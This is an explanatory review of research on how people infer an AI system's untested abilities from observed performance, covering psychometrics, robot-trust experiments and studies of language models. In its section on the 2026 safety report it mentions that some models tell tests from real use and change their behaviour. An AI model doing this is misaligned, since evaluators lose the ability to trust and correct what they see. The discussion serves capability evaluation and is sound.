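# How people infer an AI system's untested abilities from the abilities they have seen

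## The inference from tested to untested abilities

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can attempt far more tasks than anyone has time to test. Its overseers are the users, evaluators, developers and regulators who decide how far to trust, restrict or release it. They have to judge most of its abilities from the few they have seen. For example, an evaluator at an AI company might have one week to examine a new model. The model has passed the company's programming tests and answered law and biology questions about as well as a good student, but nobody has tested whether it could break into a hospital's computer network. The evaluator must still advise the company on whether to release it.

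Most overseers have to infer untested abilities from tested ones most of the time. Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that most abilities people care about have no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks take a lot of work to build. Some abilities, such as organising one particular person's calendar, are too specific to deserve one, and others, such as making new pathogens, are dangerous to work on at all. So evaluators rely on tests of other abilities. For example, they often use a score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, as a proxy for many narrower skills that nobody has measured.

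An overseer infers a system's untested skills from its tested ones by using a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves that helps predict what it will do next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of the outside world in their heads, on which they can try out alternatives before acting. An overseer's mental model of an AI system may be little more than "good at code, careless with dates". Many overseers probably start from their picture of a clever person.

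### Ability and performance

The evaluator has seen the model's performance, which is what it did on particular occasions, but the release decision depends on its ability (or capability), which is what it can do under suitable conditions. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has an ability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent. In their running example, a man called Kevin may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He can have this ability and still fail because the room is dark or he is distracted. He can also succeed without it, by getting lucky, by having memorised the labels of these particular vases, or by picking out the shabby ones, which happened to be the forgeries.

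Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. A model that repeatedly solves fresh versions of a problem can solve that kind of problem, even if it later fails at one. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompt, tools and time it was given. Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for the prompting, tools and training that bring out a system's best performance, and poor elicitation can hide an ability completely. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent abilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through further training. A failed test does not show whether an ability is latent or absent.

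Success proves only the ability that the task required, which may be narrower than the ability the overseer has in mind. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that simple shortcuts explained much of this, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT's scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar case from 2024, in which researchers trained models on records of taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, and anyone watching would have concluded that they had learned a map of the city. But their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the predictions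 was full of impossible streets and flyovers.

Failures mislead at least as often as successes. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) collects cases in which a model failed for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In one, a 2022 experiment found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher added a few worked examples to the prompt, language models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen. In other cases, the model isn't given enough time. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the same model can fail a hard mathematics problem when limited to a small number of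 steps but solve it when allowed more.

A failed test item can also have more mundane causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, unstable output and software that misreads the answer, and treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. Most interesting tasks also require several abilities at once. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated agent that must fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. If the agent fails, it may not represent the hidden object at all, may lose track of which wall hid it, or may be bad at getting around the wall. Only its results on other tasks, which demand memory or navigation alone, can narrow down the cause.

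The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), written by an international panel of experts, warned that evaluators can underestimate a model's abilities because they are limited in how they prompt it and combine it with other systems. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, still calls current assessments of what models can do unreliable. According to a press release on the 2026 report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to match. An evaluator cannot assume that such a model meets the "if it tried" condition in Harding and Sharadin's definition.

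### Firestone's argument about fair comparisons

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone made the best-known case for applying this distinction to machines. Linguists and psychologists use "competence" for what AI evaluators call "ability". Firestone borrowed the idea from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments that require no motor control, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They expect objects to fall but lack the motor control to hold on to them. The same reasoning can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but this might be because of their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned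 some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which strengthened the conclusion that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone applied this to the image-recognition systems of the time, which made bizarre-looking mistakes. One of them labelled a pattern of grey bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". The system had to pick from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "some grey bars", so such errors need not mean that machines process images in a fundamentally different way, as many researchers had concluded. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the same kind of list, the people tended to agree with the machine more often than chance would predict. Other failures remained even after allowing for such constraints. Nine image-recognition networks stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem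 people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone took this to be a real gap in those networks' abilities, comparable to Nim's.

Firestone was asking whether machines resemble human minds, so not all of his advice applies to oversight. Handicapping a machine with human limits, such as a simulated retina, may reveal a resemblance, but it doesn't show a safety evaluator the most the machine can do. Evaluators can still follow his order of work by removing obstacles unrelated to the ability, testing again, and concluding that the ability is missing only if the failure persists.

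A determined defender can explain away any failure like this. Firestone concedes that a still more accommodating test might succeed, and claims only that each fair test leaves fewer excuses. In practice, it can be hard to tell an excuse from a real limit. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles in which a language model must continue a pattern of letters. Models did well with the ordinary alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version required counting, which language models of that time did badly without a tool for running code. The dispute matters less to an overseer than to a psychologist. If users will have the tool, the evaluator should test the model with it.

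### Over-attribution and under-attribution

An overseer can over-attribute, which means believing that a system has an ability it lacks or is better at something than it is, or under-attribute, which means failing to credit the system with an ability it has. For example, a user who over-attributes might have the system prepare a tax return and then file the wrong figures, while a user who under-attributes might spend an evening on work that the system would have done correctly in a minute.

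A safety evaluator's mistakes do more harm, mostly to other people. If the evaluator wrongly concludes that the new model can break into networks, the company delays or restricts a useful product and uses testing time that was needed for another danger. If the evaluator misses an ability that the model does have, the company releases it without safeguards, and attackers may discover the ability first. Over-attribution can also be dangerous, because a company that overrates a model's judgement may let it run unsupervised. But over-attribution tends to be easier to discover, because somebody sets the task and can watch the system fail, whereas an overseer who underrates the system usually never sets the task.

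Millière and Rathkopf connect the two errors to two biases. Anthropomorphic bias, the unjustified attribution of human qualities to a machine, tends to cause over-attribution. Anthropocentric bias, the unjustified use of human standards, tends to cause under-attribution, for example when a researcher assumes that failure on a test always means that the ability is missing. They suspect that many researchers fall into anthropocentric bias because they reasonably want to avoid anthropomorphic bias. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, adds "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. A critic who dismisses a system over one arithmetic slip is probably doing this, since people often make such slips too.

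### How people judge other people

People have long inferred each other's untested abilities from the ones they have seen, and the inference often works. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the rest. Later researchers found the same pattern across very different mental tests. Statisticians can summarise much of this overlap in a single dimension, called the general factor. A teacher who knows only that a pupil is good at geometry can therefore do better than chance by expecting the pupil to be good at Latin too. The correlations are far from perfect, and they describe a population, so any one pupil may be an exception. Whether AI systems also have a general factor is a separate empirical question.

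People also infer more than the facts allow. In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike examined army officers' ratings of their subordinates' intelligence, physique, leadership and character. The ratings agreed with one another too closely to be accurate, as though each officer had based them all on one overall impression. Thorndike called this a halo, and psychologists now call it the halo effect when a good impression in one area spreads to others. Unlike the general factor, which is a property of the people being judged, the halo effect is an error made by the judge. A user who trusts a chatbot's arithmetic because its prose is elegant may be drawing on both, and cannot easily tell how much each contributes to that trust.

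### The item response model

Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests, have a formula for the sound part of this reasoning. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that anyone who reads a test score as a measure of ability is already assuming some theory of how ability produces answers, usually without stating it. The item response model is one such theory. It underlies many standardised exams that adapt to the test-taker, and a growing number of AI evaluations. In its simplest form it gives every agent one number for ability and every task one number for difficulty, on the same scale:

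P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 0.50. The chance rises to 0.88 when ability is two points above difficulty and falls to 0.12 when it is two points below.

Suppose an observer knows that an agent's ability is either 0 or 2 and considers the two equally likely. An agent of ability 0 would pass a hard task of difficulty 2 with probability 0.12, and an agent of ability 2 would pass it with probability 0.50, so the observer predicts a pass with the average probability, 0.31. For an easy task of difficulty 0, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.88, which average to 0.69.

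If the agent passes the hard task, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is the more able one from 0.50 to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.12), or 0.81. Its predicted chance of success on the easy task becomes 0.81 × 0.88 + 0.19 × 0.50, or 0.81. If the agent had failed the easy task instead, the probability that it is the more able one would have fallen to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.50), or 0.19, lowering its predicted chance of success on the hard task.

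| Observation | Prediction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the hard task | Success on the easy task | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Fails the hard task | Success on the easy task | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Passes the easy task | Success on the hard task | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Fails the easy task | Success on the hard task | 0.31 | 0.19 |

An observer who reasons like this changes their predictions most after a surprising result, such as a single brilliant answer or silly mistake, and little after an easy success.

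An agent might produce both results, passing the hard task and failing the easy one. The weaker agent does this with probability 0.12 × 0.50 and the abler one with probability 0.50 × 0.12, about 6 percent in each case, so the observer returns to even odds. Under the formula, this pattern can only be luck, because the formula assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent.

For people taking an exam, this is a tolerable approximation. An AI system may violate it for the reason Firestone gave. It takes in input differently from people, works under different limits and has different ways of responding, so different things make a task hard for it. Training also affects which tasks are hard. A driver with a map can handle a detour easily, but detours made the taxi models fail badly, because their training data consisted of sensible routes. Even a single task may not have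 one stable difficulty. Jo and Wilson note that rewording a question can shift a model's results systematically, while the usual theories treat errors as random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged" because they still fail at some tasks that look simple. If the evaluator's new model is jagged, its success on the hard programming tests still proves that it can program. But the evaluator can no longer rely on the step from 0.69 to 0.81, because a task that looks easier than those tests may be harder for this model.

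## Robot and chatbot experiments on task similarity and presentation

The item response formula accounts for a task's difficulty but not its type, so passing a law exam slightly raises an agent's estimated chance of being able to park a car. People who see a robot succeed at a task also expect more of it, but mostly at similar tasks. People's expectations also change in response to cues that carry little or no information about ability, such as small talk and the length of an answer.

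### Similar tasks and easier tasks

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how trust in a robot spreads from one task to another. They defined trust as the belief that the robot can complete a given task, so their participants were in effect attributing abilities to it. They ran the same experiment in two settings with 32 people, mostly in their twenties. In the household setting, a real one-armed robot picked up objects such as a lemon or a glass cup, or found its way around a laboratory that resembled a studio apartment. In the driving setting, participants wore a virtual reality headset and sat in the driver's seat of a simulated self-driving car, which parked, merged into traffic and drove through roundabouts.

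Each setting had twelve tasks. Participants first sorted them by category (for example, grasping or navigation) and by difficulty. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the robot to succeed at three tasks that they would not see it attempt. Next they watched it attempt two other tasks from the same category and of similar difficulty. It either succeeded at both or failed at both. The researchers had programmed these outcomes and kept the failures mild, with the arm missing the object or the car stopping in the wrong place. Finally, participants rated the three unseen tasks again.

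After the household demonstrations, trust in an unseen task differed from trust in the demonstrated task by an average of only 0.28 points if the two tasks were in the same category, compared with 1.78 points if they were in different categories. The demonstrations changed people's ratings in both categories, but more for tasks in the same category as the demonstration. Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about their general trust in the robot. Their answers had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as the demonstration, but only 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in tasks of another category. A survey of people's general trust in AI is therefore a poor guide to what they expect it to do on any particular task.

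Task difficulty also affected trust. People who saw the robot succeed at a hard task trusted it with easier ones, but people who saw it succeed at an easy task were more reluctant to trust it with harder ones. In the driving setting, trust in the demonstrated task and trust in the new task differed by 1.25 points when the new task was easier and by 2.43 when it was harder. This fits the item response formula, but the measure exaggerates the agreement because people tend to rate a harder task lower before they see anything. A large difference afterwards therefore doesn't prove that they learned less from the demonstration. The formula also implies that failure at an easy task should greatly reduce trust in the robot at harder ones. One participant reasoned this way, doubting that a robot that could not get around a stationary object could follow a moving one. The results for failures pointed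 in that direction but were not statistically significant.

Task similarity is a sensible guide to what a household robot can do, because the same arm and software that lift a lemon also lift an apple. It is less clear which tasks are similar for a language model. Each participant saw only two demonstrations and faced no penalty for wrong predictions. Other researchers have since used far more data to measure how people revise their beliefs about a language model from one exam question to another.

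### Three models of how trust spreads

Soh and colleagues then wrote three computer models to predict the participants' ratings. All three place each task at a point in an abstract space based on the words that describe it, so "pick and place an apple" lands near "pick and place a lemon". The robot's performance on one task affects the predicted trust in it for nearby tasks.

The Bayesian model starts with an estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed at each task. After each demonstration, it updates all the estimates by Bayes' rule, changing them most for tasks similar to the one demonstrated. Similarity alone cannot explain why trust transfers more easily from hard tasks to easy ones than the reverse, because it is the same in both directions. The most accurate version therefore starts with a few imagined past successes and failures, which lower its initial estimates for hard tasks.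 The neural network model does not assume that people follow Bayes' rule. It keeps a running summary of what the robot has done and learns from the participants' data how to update that summary. The hybrid model performs the Bayesian update and then corrects the result with a small neural network.

The researchers tested the models on people whose ratings they had left out of training, and then on tasks they had left out. They compared the models with an older kind, which gives the robot a single trust score for all tasks, and with a baseline of constant trust. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.16 is about one point on the participants' seven-point scale.

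| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Neural network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Bayesian | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Single trust score | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

All three models beat the single score in every column, most clearly on new tasks. This is good evidence that people keep something closer to a list of abilities than an overall grade. The evidence for preferring one of the three models over the others is much weaker. Soh and colleagues concluded from the hybrid's success that human trust is not purely Bayesian, but the hybrid's lead over the Bayesian model ranges from 0.003 to 0.023, with standard errors of about 0.01.

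After a demonstration in which the robot got around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the hybrid model predicted more trust for going to the table (0.86) than for picking up a banana (0.61). It also mistakenly predicted trust of 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon", because the description resembles those of the other navigation tasks and the model did not account for physical constraints. A person would not make this mistake about a robot, but an overseer who groups an AI system's tasks by how they are described might well make a subtler one.

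### Ability and intention

A person may refuse to give a task to a robot they believe is fully able to do it. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, separated judgements of a robot's ability from decisions to rely on it in an online game with 400 players. In each round, a simulated drone had to choose between two locations, and the player either let it choose or gave up points to take control. The drones differed in capability, which was how often they succeeded in bad weather, and in intention, which the researchers defined as what people believe the robot is trying to achieve. In this game, intention was the drone's willingness to take risks, since some drones went after many targets in a storm and others preferred a few targets under a clear sky.

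Players learned about their drone over five rounds of searching for targets. They then decided whether to let it make maps and fight fires, without seeing the results. Mapping required the same skill in bad weather as searching but involved no choice between safe and risky options. Fire-fighting involved that choice but required a new skill. As the researchers had predicted, players' ratings of capability changed less between searching and mapping (by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1) than between searching and fire-fighting (0.17). Their ratings of risk appetite changed more for mapping (0.22) than for fire-fighting (0.16). The differences are small, but they suggest that people apply their beliefs about capability and risk appetite to new tasks separately.

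Players handed over control more readily to a drone they thought was capable, and to one they thought took about as much risk as they would. So a regulator who sees users giving an AI system little control can't conclude that they underrate its abilities, because they may dislike how it uses them.

Caution also made a lack of ability harder to recognize. When the drone was both incapable and risk-averse, only 52.5 percent of players identified it correctly at the end, and 22.5 percent called it highly capable but conservative. It had often succeeded because it picked the safer location each time. Half of the 400 players believed that another person was steering, although the same software made the choices. In that group, 52.5 percent thought the incapable, cautious drone was capable. People could overestimate an AI system that gets only easy work in the same way.

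The players who believed they had a human partner reported more trust overall, but they did not rate the drone's capability significantly higher or hand over control significantly more often. Xie and colleagues suggest that these players may have thought of capability as belonging to the drone, whoever was steering it.

### Predicting a person and predicting an AI

Being able to tell when another person is about to fail would be a good reason to prefer a human partner. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested this ability in *Human control redressed*, using a video game in which the player must land a spaceship between two flags on the moon. In Zurich, 119 students first played 30 rounds themselves and landed safely only about one time in ten. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of recorded landing attempts, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human operator, and guessed how each would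 end. The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often.

The human pilot tended to steady the ship above the landing pad and then descend. The AI pilot, a neural network trained by trial and error, usually came down outside the flags and slid along the ground to the middle. Students who knew which pilot they were watching correctly predicted 69.8 percent of the human's successes and 65.9 percent of the human's failures, compared with 61.6 and 54.2 percent for the AI. The gap was about the same among students who had no information about the pilot, so the unfamiliar flying probably caused it, rather than the label "AI". Because 60 percent of the landings succeeded, guessing "success" every time would have been about as accurate for the AI as the students' predictions were.

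The students did not notice the gap. When asked how many landings they had predicted correctly, they gave about the same number for both pilots. Those who had landed the ship more often themselves were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. The AI was small, and all the predictions concerned a single task. But the students watched most of each attempt before guessing. An overseer who has to predict performance on a task that nobody has tried has less to go on, and their own skill may give them only false confidence.

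### A robot that talks

People judge a machine by how it presents itself as well as by what it does. Many studies vary either a robot's speech or its competence, as *What Am I?* (2024) notes, so they cannot compare the two. Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015) varied both in *Perceived Robot Capability*. They made eight videos in which a robot enters a kitchen and takes a meal out of a microwave while a man washes dishes nearby. The robot drops the meal in half of the videos. In each video, it says nothing, warns the man that it is about to move backwards, chats with him about a basketball game, or both warns and chats.

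The analysis covered 186 people, who each watched two of the videos and then rated how capable each robot was of fourteen practical jobs, including laundry, lawn work and child care. Whether the robot dropped the meal had the largest effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, robots that succeeded averaged 5.30 for physical ability and robots that failed averaged 4.04. Robots that spoke also scored higher than silent ones, at 4.74 against 4.35. The effect of speech was almost a third as large as the effect of success, even though the robots talked about basketball, which has no bearing on their ability to do jobs like laundry.

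Failure seems to lower a robot's score more when the robot chats. Among robots that succeeded, the chatty ones scored higher than those that only gave warnings (5.59 against 5.18), but among robots that dropped the meal, the chatty ones scored lower (3.93 against 4.14). The statistical analysis did not confirm this reversal, but the viewers' comments support it. Some found it odd that a robot that could chat neither noticed nor mentioned the meal on the floor. Others said that the warnings had shown them the robot's limits.

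In a smaller study, Cha and colleagues doubled the speed at which the robot fetched the meal. Viewers noticed, but their ratings barely changed. The researchers call this under-perception because viewers gave the robot little credit for a real improvement. But the viewers' response made sense, because the questions were about what else the robot could do. One viewer remarked that its speed had no bearing on its ability to do other tasks.

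### The wording and length of answers

Users often can't see a chatbot's mistakes the way they can see a meal on the floor, because they have only the text to go by. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge answers from that text. Their 301 American participants read questions together with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models, now old, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions mostly beyond the participants' own knowledge, and a version of GPT-4o, which answered trivia questions.

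A language model assigns each possible answer a probability, which ordinary users do not see. The researchers used this probability as the model's confidence and compared it with the participants' estimates in two ways. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the two kinds of confidence match the model's accuracy. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers described it as a disconnect between what the models know and what people think they know. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers measured this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

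| Model | Discrimination by the model's confidence | Discrimination by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Participants also overestimated accuracy, particularly on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions spread roughly evenly across levels of model confidence. GPT-3.5 answered only 55 percent of these correctly and PaLM2 50 percent, so people who expected an ordinary mix of questions would have guessed too high. The choice of questions cannot explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

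In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of varying length that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' trust closely followed this wording, whether or not it reflected the model's actual confidence. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements of the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text did not help them, since discrimination was about the same for long explanations (0.54) and bare statements (0.57).

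The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-probability answer. Both gaps narrowed in these cases. Participants recognised doubtful answers more often, but their final answers to the exam questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

These participants judged single answers rather than untested abilities, but overseers build up their estimate of an ability from such judgements. A user who mistakes ten long, wrong answers about tax law for correct ones will expect the chatbot to answer an eleventh question correctly, and perhaps to handle a contract too.

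### Attributing a mind and attributing a skill

Cha and colleagues suspected that speech makes people think of a robot as human, and that they then credit it with human abilities. This explanation links the belief that a machine has a mind (intentions, feelings or awareness) to the belief that it will succeed at a task, but people can hold either belief without the other. The owner of a chess program may expect it to win without thinking that it wants to, and a child may believe that a toy robot is sad without expecting it to do anything useful. Cha and colleagues did not measure whether viewers attributed a mind to the talking robot, so their explanation remains a guess.

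Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to a test in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to one of four groups. Three groups watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched nothing. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers used a statistical analysis to sort the capacities into three categories, which they called cognitive (such as remembering and reasoning), emotional (which included having intentions and being self-aware) and physiological.

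| Capacities | Companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two kinds of rating but not the third. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had also inferred capacities that it had not mentioned. Viewers of the companion video reported less trust in the models' outputs (4.31) than viewers of the tool video (4.77).

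In August 2025 the team repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictitious chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time and contradicted itself half the time. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities but hardly changed how much people relied on Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta 77 percent of the time after the companion video and 74 to 76 percent of the time in the other groups, a difference that chance could easily explain. The machine video made people less likely to go along with Theta when it contradicted itself.

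One result does connect beliefs about mental capacities to reliance. Across all the groups, people who gave language models higher cognitive ratings agreed with Theta more often, and each extra point on the scale went with roughly 18 percent higher odds of agreement. Emotional ratings did not predict agreement. But the cognitive list included "knowing things" and "doing computations", which are close to being skills, and we would expect people who think a chatbot knows things to rely on it more for facts. The analysis was also exploratory, and a correlation cannot show whether the beliefs came before the reliance.

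So there is a link between skill-like mental capacities and reliance, but no good evidence that believing in a chatbot's feelings or intentions makes people expect more skill from it. However, Chen and colleagues measured agreement on trivia and did not ask what else participants thought the chatbot could do. Their data also hint that a few minutes with an unreliable chatbot can lower people's ratings of language models' cognitive capacities, partly undoing the effect of the companion video. Among people who had watched that video, those who had already worked through the questions with Theta gave lower ratings (5.41) than those who had not (5.83). The tool group showed a similar drop.

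## The human generalization function, measured in 19,000 judgements

The robot experiments used a few dozen tasks at most. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference for language models, using thousands of exam questions. They describe this inference with a function, b(x | x′, f), which gives a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. The person has seen the model answer question x′ but not x.

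Before seeing any answer, the person has a prior belief, b(x | f). The update is the new belief minus the prior. For example, someone might give a model a 70 percent chance of answering a metabolism question correctly, see it get a chemistry question wrong, and lower the chance to 50 percent, an update of −0.20. Vafa and colleagues call b the human generalization function. It describes what people believe, whether or not they are right.

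### The survey

The researchers took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks. The 57 subjects of the MMLU exam made up most of the tasks, and the other 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems chosen because language models did poorly on them. Online respondents who passed two comprehension checks each worked through 15 pairs of questions. For every pair, they estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered the other, and then revised their estimate. They knew the answers came from a language model but not which one.

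In a pilot survey with random pairs, most estimates did not change. To avoid spending most of their budget on pairs that left estimates unchanged, the researchers switched to a bandit method, which favours options that have worked well so far but keeps trying others. They ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions and the rest from elsewhere, in case the predictions missed useful pairs.

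The seven stages produced 18,480 judgements. For a final test, at least eight people judged each of 492 further pairs, and the researchers kept the majority response for each pair. Those 492 responses bring the total to the published 18,972. Because the researchers were looking for pairs that would change people's minds, updates are more common in their data than they would be among random pairs.

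### When people change their minds

Vafa and colleagues call the human generalization function sparse because seeing a model answer one question usually doesn't change people's beliefs about how it will answer another. This is often reasonable, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is very little evidence of a model's ability to do arithmetic. But sparse updating may lead people who test models for dangerous abilities to miss some, if a surprising success doesn't prompt them to look further.

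The researchers used the trained BERT to predict, for 10,000 random pairs, how likely people were to change their minds if the model answered x′ correctly and if it answered incorrectly. The predicted chance of an update averaged 0.32 after a correct answer and 0.46 after an error. The survey responses showed the same pattern.

People might react more to errors simply because they expect success. Suppose someone gives a model a 60 percent chance of answering correctly, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen it get six of ten answers right. One more correct answer should raise the estimate to 7/11, or 64 percent, and one more error should lower it to 6/11, or 55 percent. The error changes the estimate more, so the change is more likely to be large enough for the person to report.

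Question difficulty also matters. BERT predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would affect them. One respondent explained a change in expectations by saying "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". The item response formula, which places questions on a single scale of difficulty, has the same asymmetry, so people may be ranking questions that way too.

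### How predictable the updates are

Vafa and colleagues measured BERT's success by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the same measure as the discrimination scores in the study of chatbot explanations. Here, AUC is the chance that BERT gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that changed people's minds than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing would again score 0.5.

| Predictor | Information it used | AUC |
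|---|---|---|
| Simplest baseline | Whether the model answered x′ correctly | 0.60 |
| Baseline with task | The same, and whether both questions came from one task | 0.69 |
| BERT | Text of both questions, after training on the survey | 0.81 |
| Llama-2 13B | Text of both questions, after training on the survey | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | Text of both questions, with ten examples in the prompt | 0.64 |

BERT's lead over the baselines shows that people generalize in consistent ways that depend on what the questions are about. If each respondent had followed their own rule, nobody could have predicted the majority's response from the text.

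The figure of 0.81 probably overstates how well BERT would do on ordinary pairs. Two thirds of the test pairs came from the 1 percent that BERT had rated most likely to change minds, and the rest came from the 1 percent it had rated least likely, so the test left out the less certain cases in between. This selection may also favour BERT over the other predictors. Vafa and colleagues suggest that larger language models have lost some of the information needed to predict how people generalize. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-4 was given ten examples while BERT trained on 18,480, and Llama-2 did almost as well as BERT after the same training.

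### How a better model can do worse

Developers usually compare models on a fixed set of questions. A model that correctly answers every question its rival does, plus some others, will score higher on that set. Vafa and colleagues say that such a model dominates its rival. But users choose what to ask based on what they believe about the model, so a dominant model can do worse in use if it leads people to ask questions it gets wrong.

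In their example, two models can both do arithmetic. The narrow model can do nothing else, while the broad model can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user has 100 questions of each of the three kinds. After trying the narrow model, the user sees that it can only do arithmetic and gives it just those 100 questions, which it answers correctly. After trying the broad model, the user concludes that it is good at mathematics in general and gives it all 300. It gets 200 right, so its accuracy in use is 67 percent, compared with 100 percent for the narrow model.

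The broad model still produced twice as many correct answers, so whether the user is worse off with it depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth −a, the broad model is worth 200 − 100a and the narrow model is worth 100. The broad model is the worse choice when a is greater than 1, meaning that a mistake does more harm than a correct answer does good. A user who knew about the gap in the broad model's abilities would always do better with the broad model.

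Vafa and colleagues also prove that this reversal is possible for almost any pair of models in which one dominates the other. They imagine users who give the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. A better model is therefore not guaranteed to do better in use, but the proof does not show how often real users choose so badly.

Economists have reached related conclusions by other routes. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) models an AI that makes choices for a user, such as how much to give to a charity. In one version of the model, users notice only part of the gap between the AI's choices and the ones they would want, so narrowing the gap can leave them worse off. Suppose users notice half of the gap, the harm is the square of the gap, and deciding alone does a harm of 2. If the gap is 3, the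 AI would do a harm of 9. The user expects a harm of 1.5², or 2.25, and sensibly decides alone. If the developer then narrows the gap to 2, the user expects a harm of only 1 and hands over the decision, but the real harm is 4, twice the harm of deciding alone. He and colleagues also found evidence of this misperception, since people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to what people choose on average than to what GPT-4o chose.

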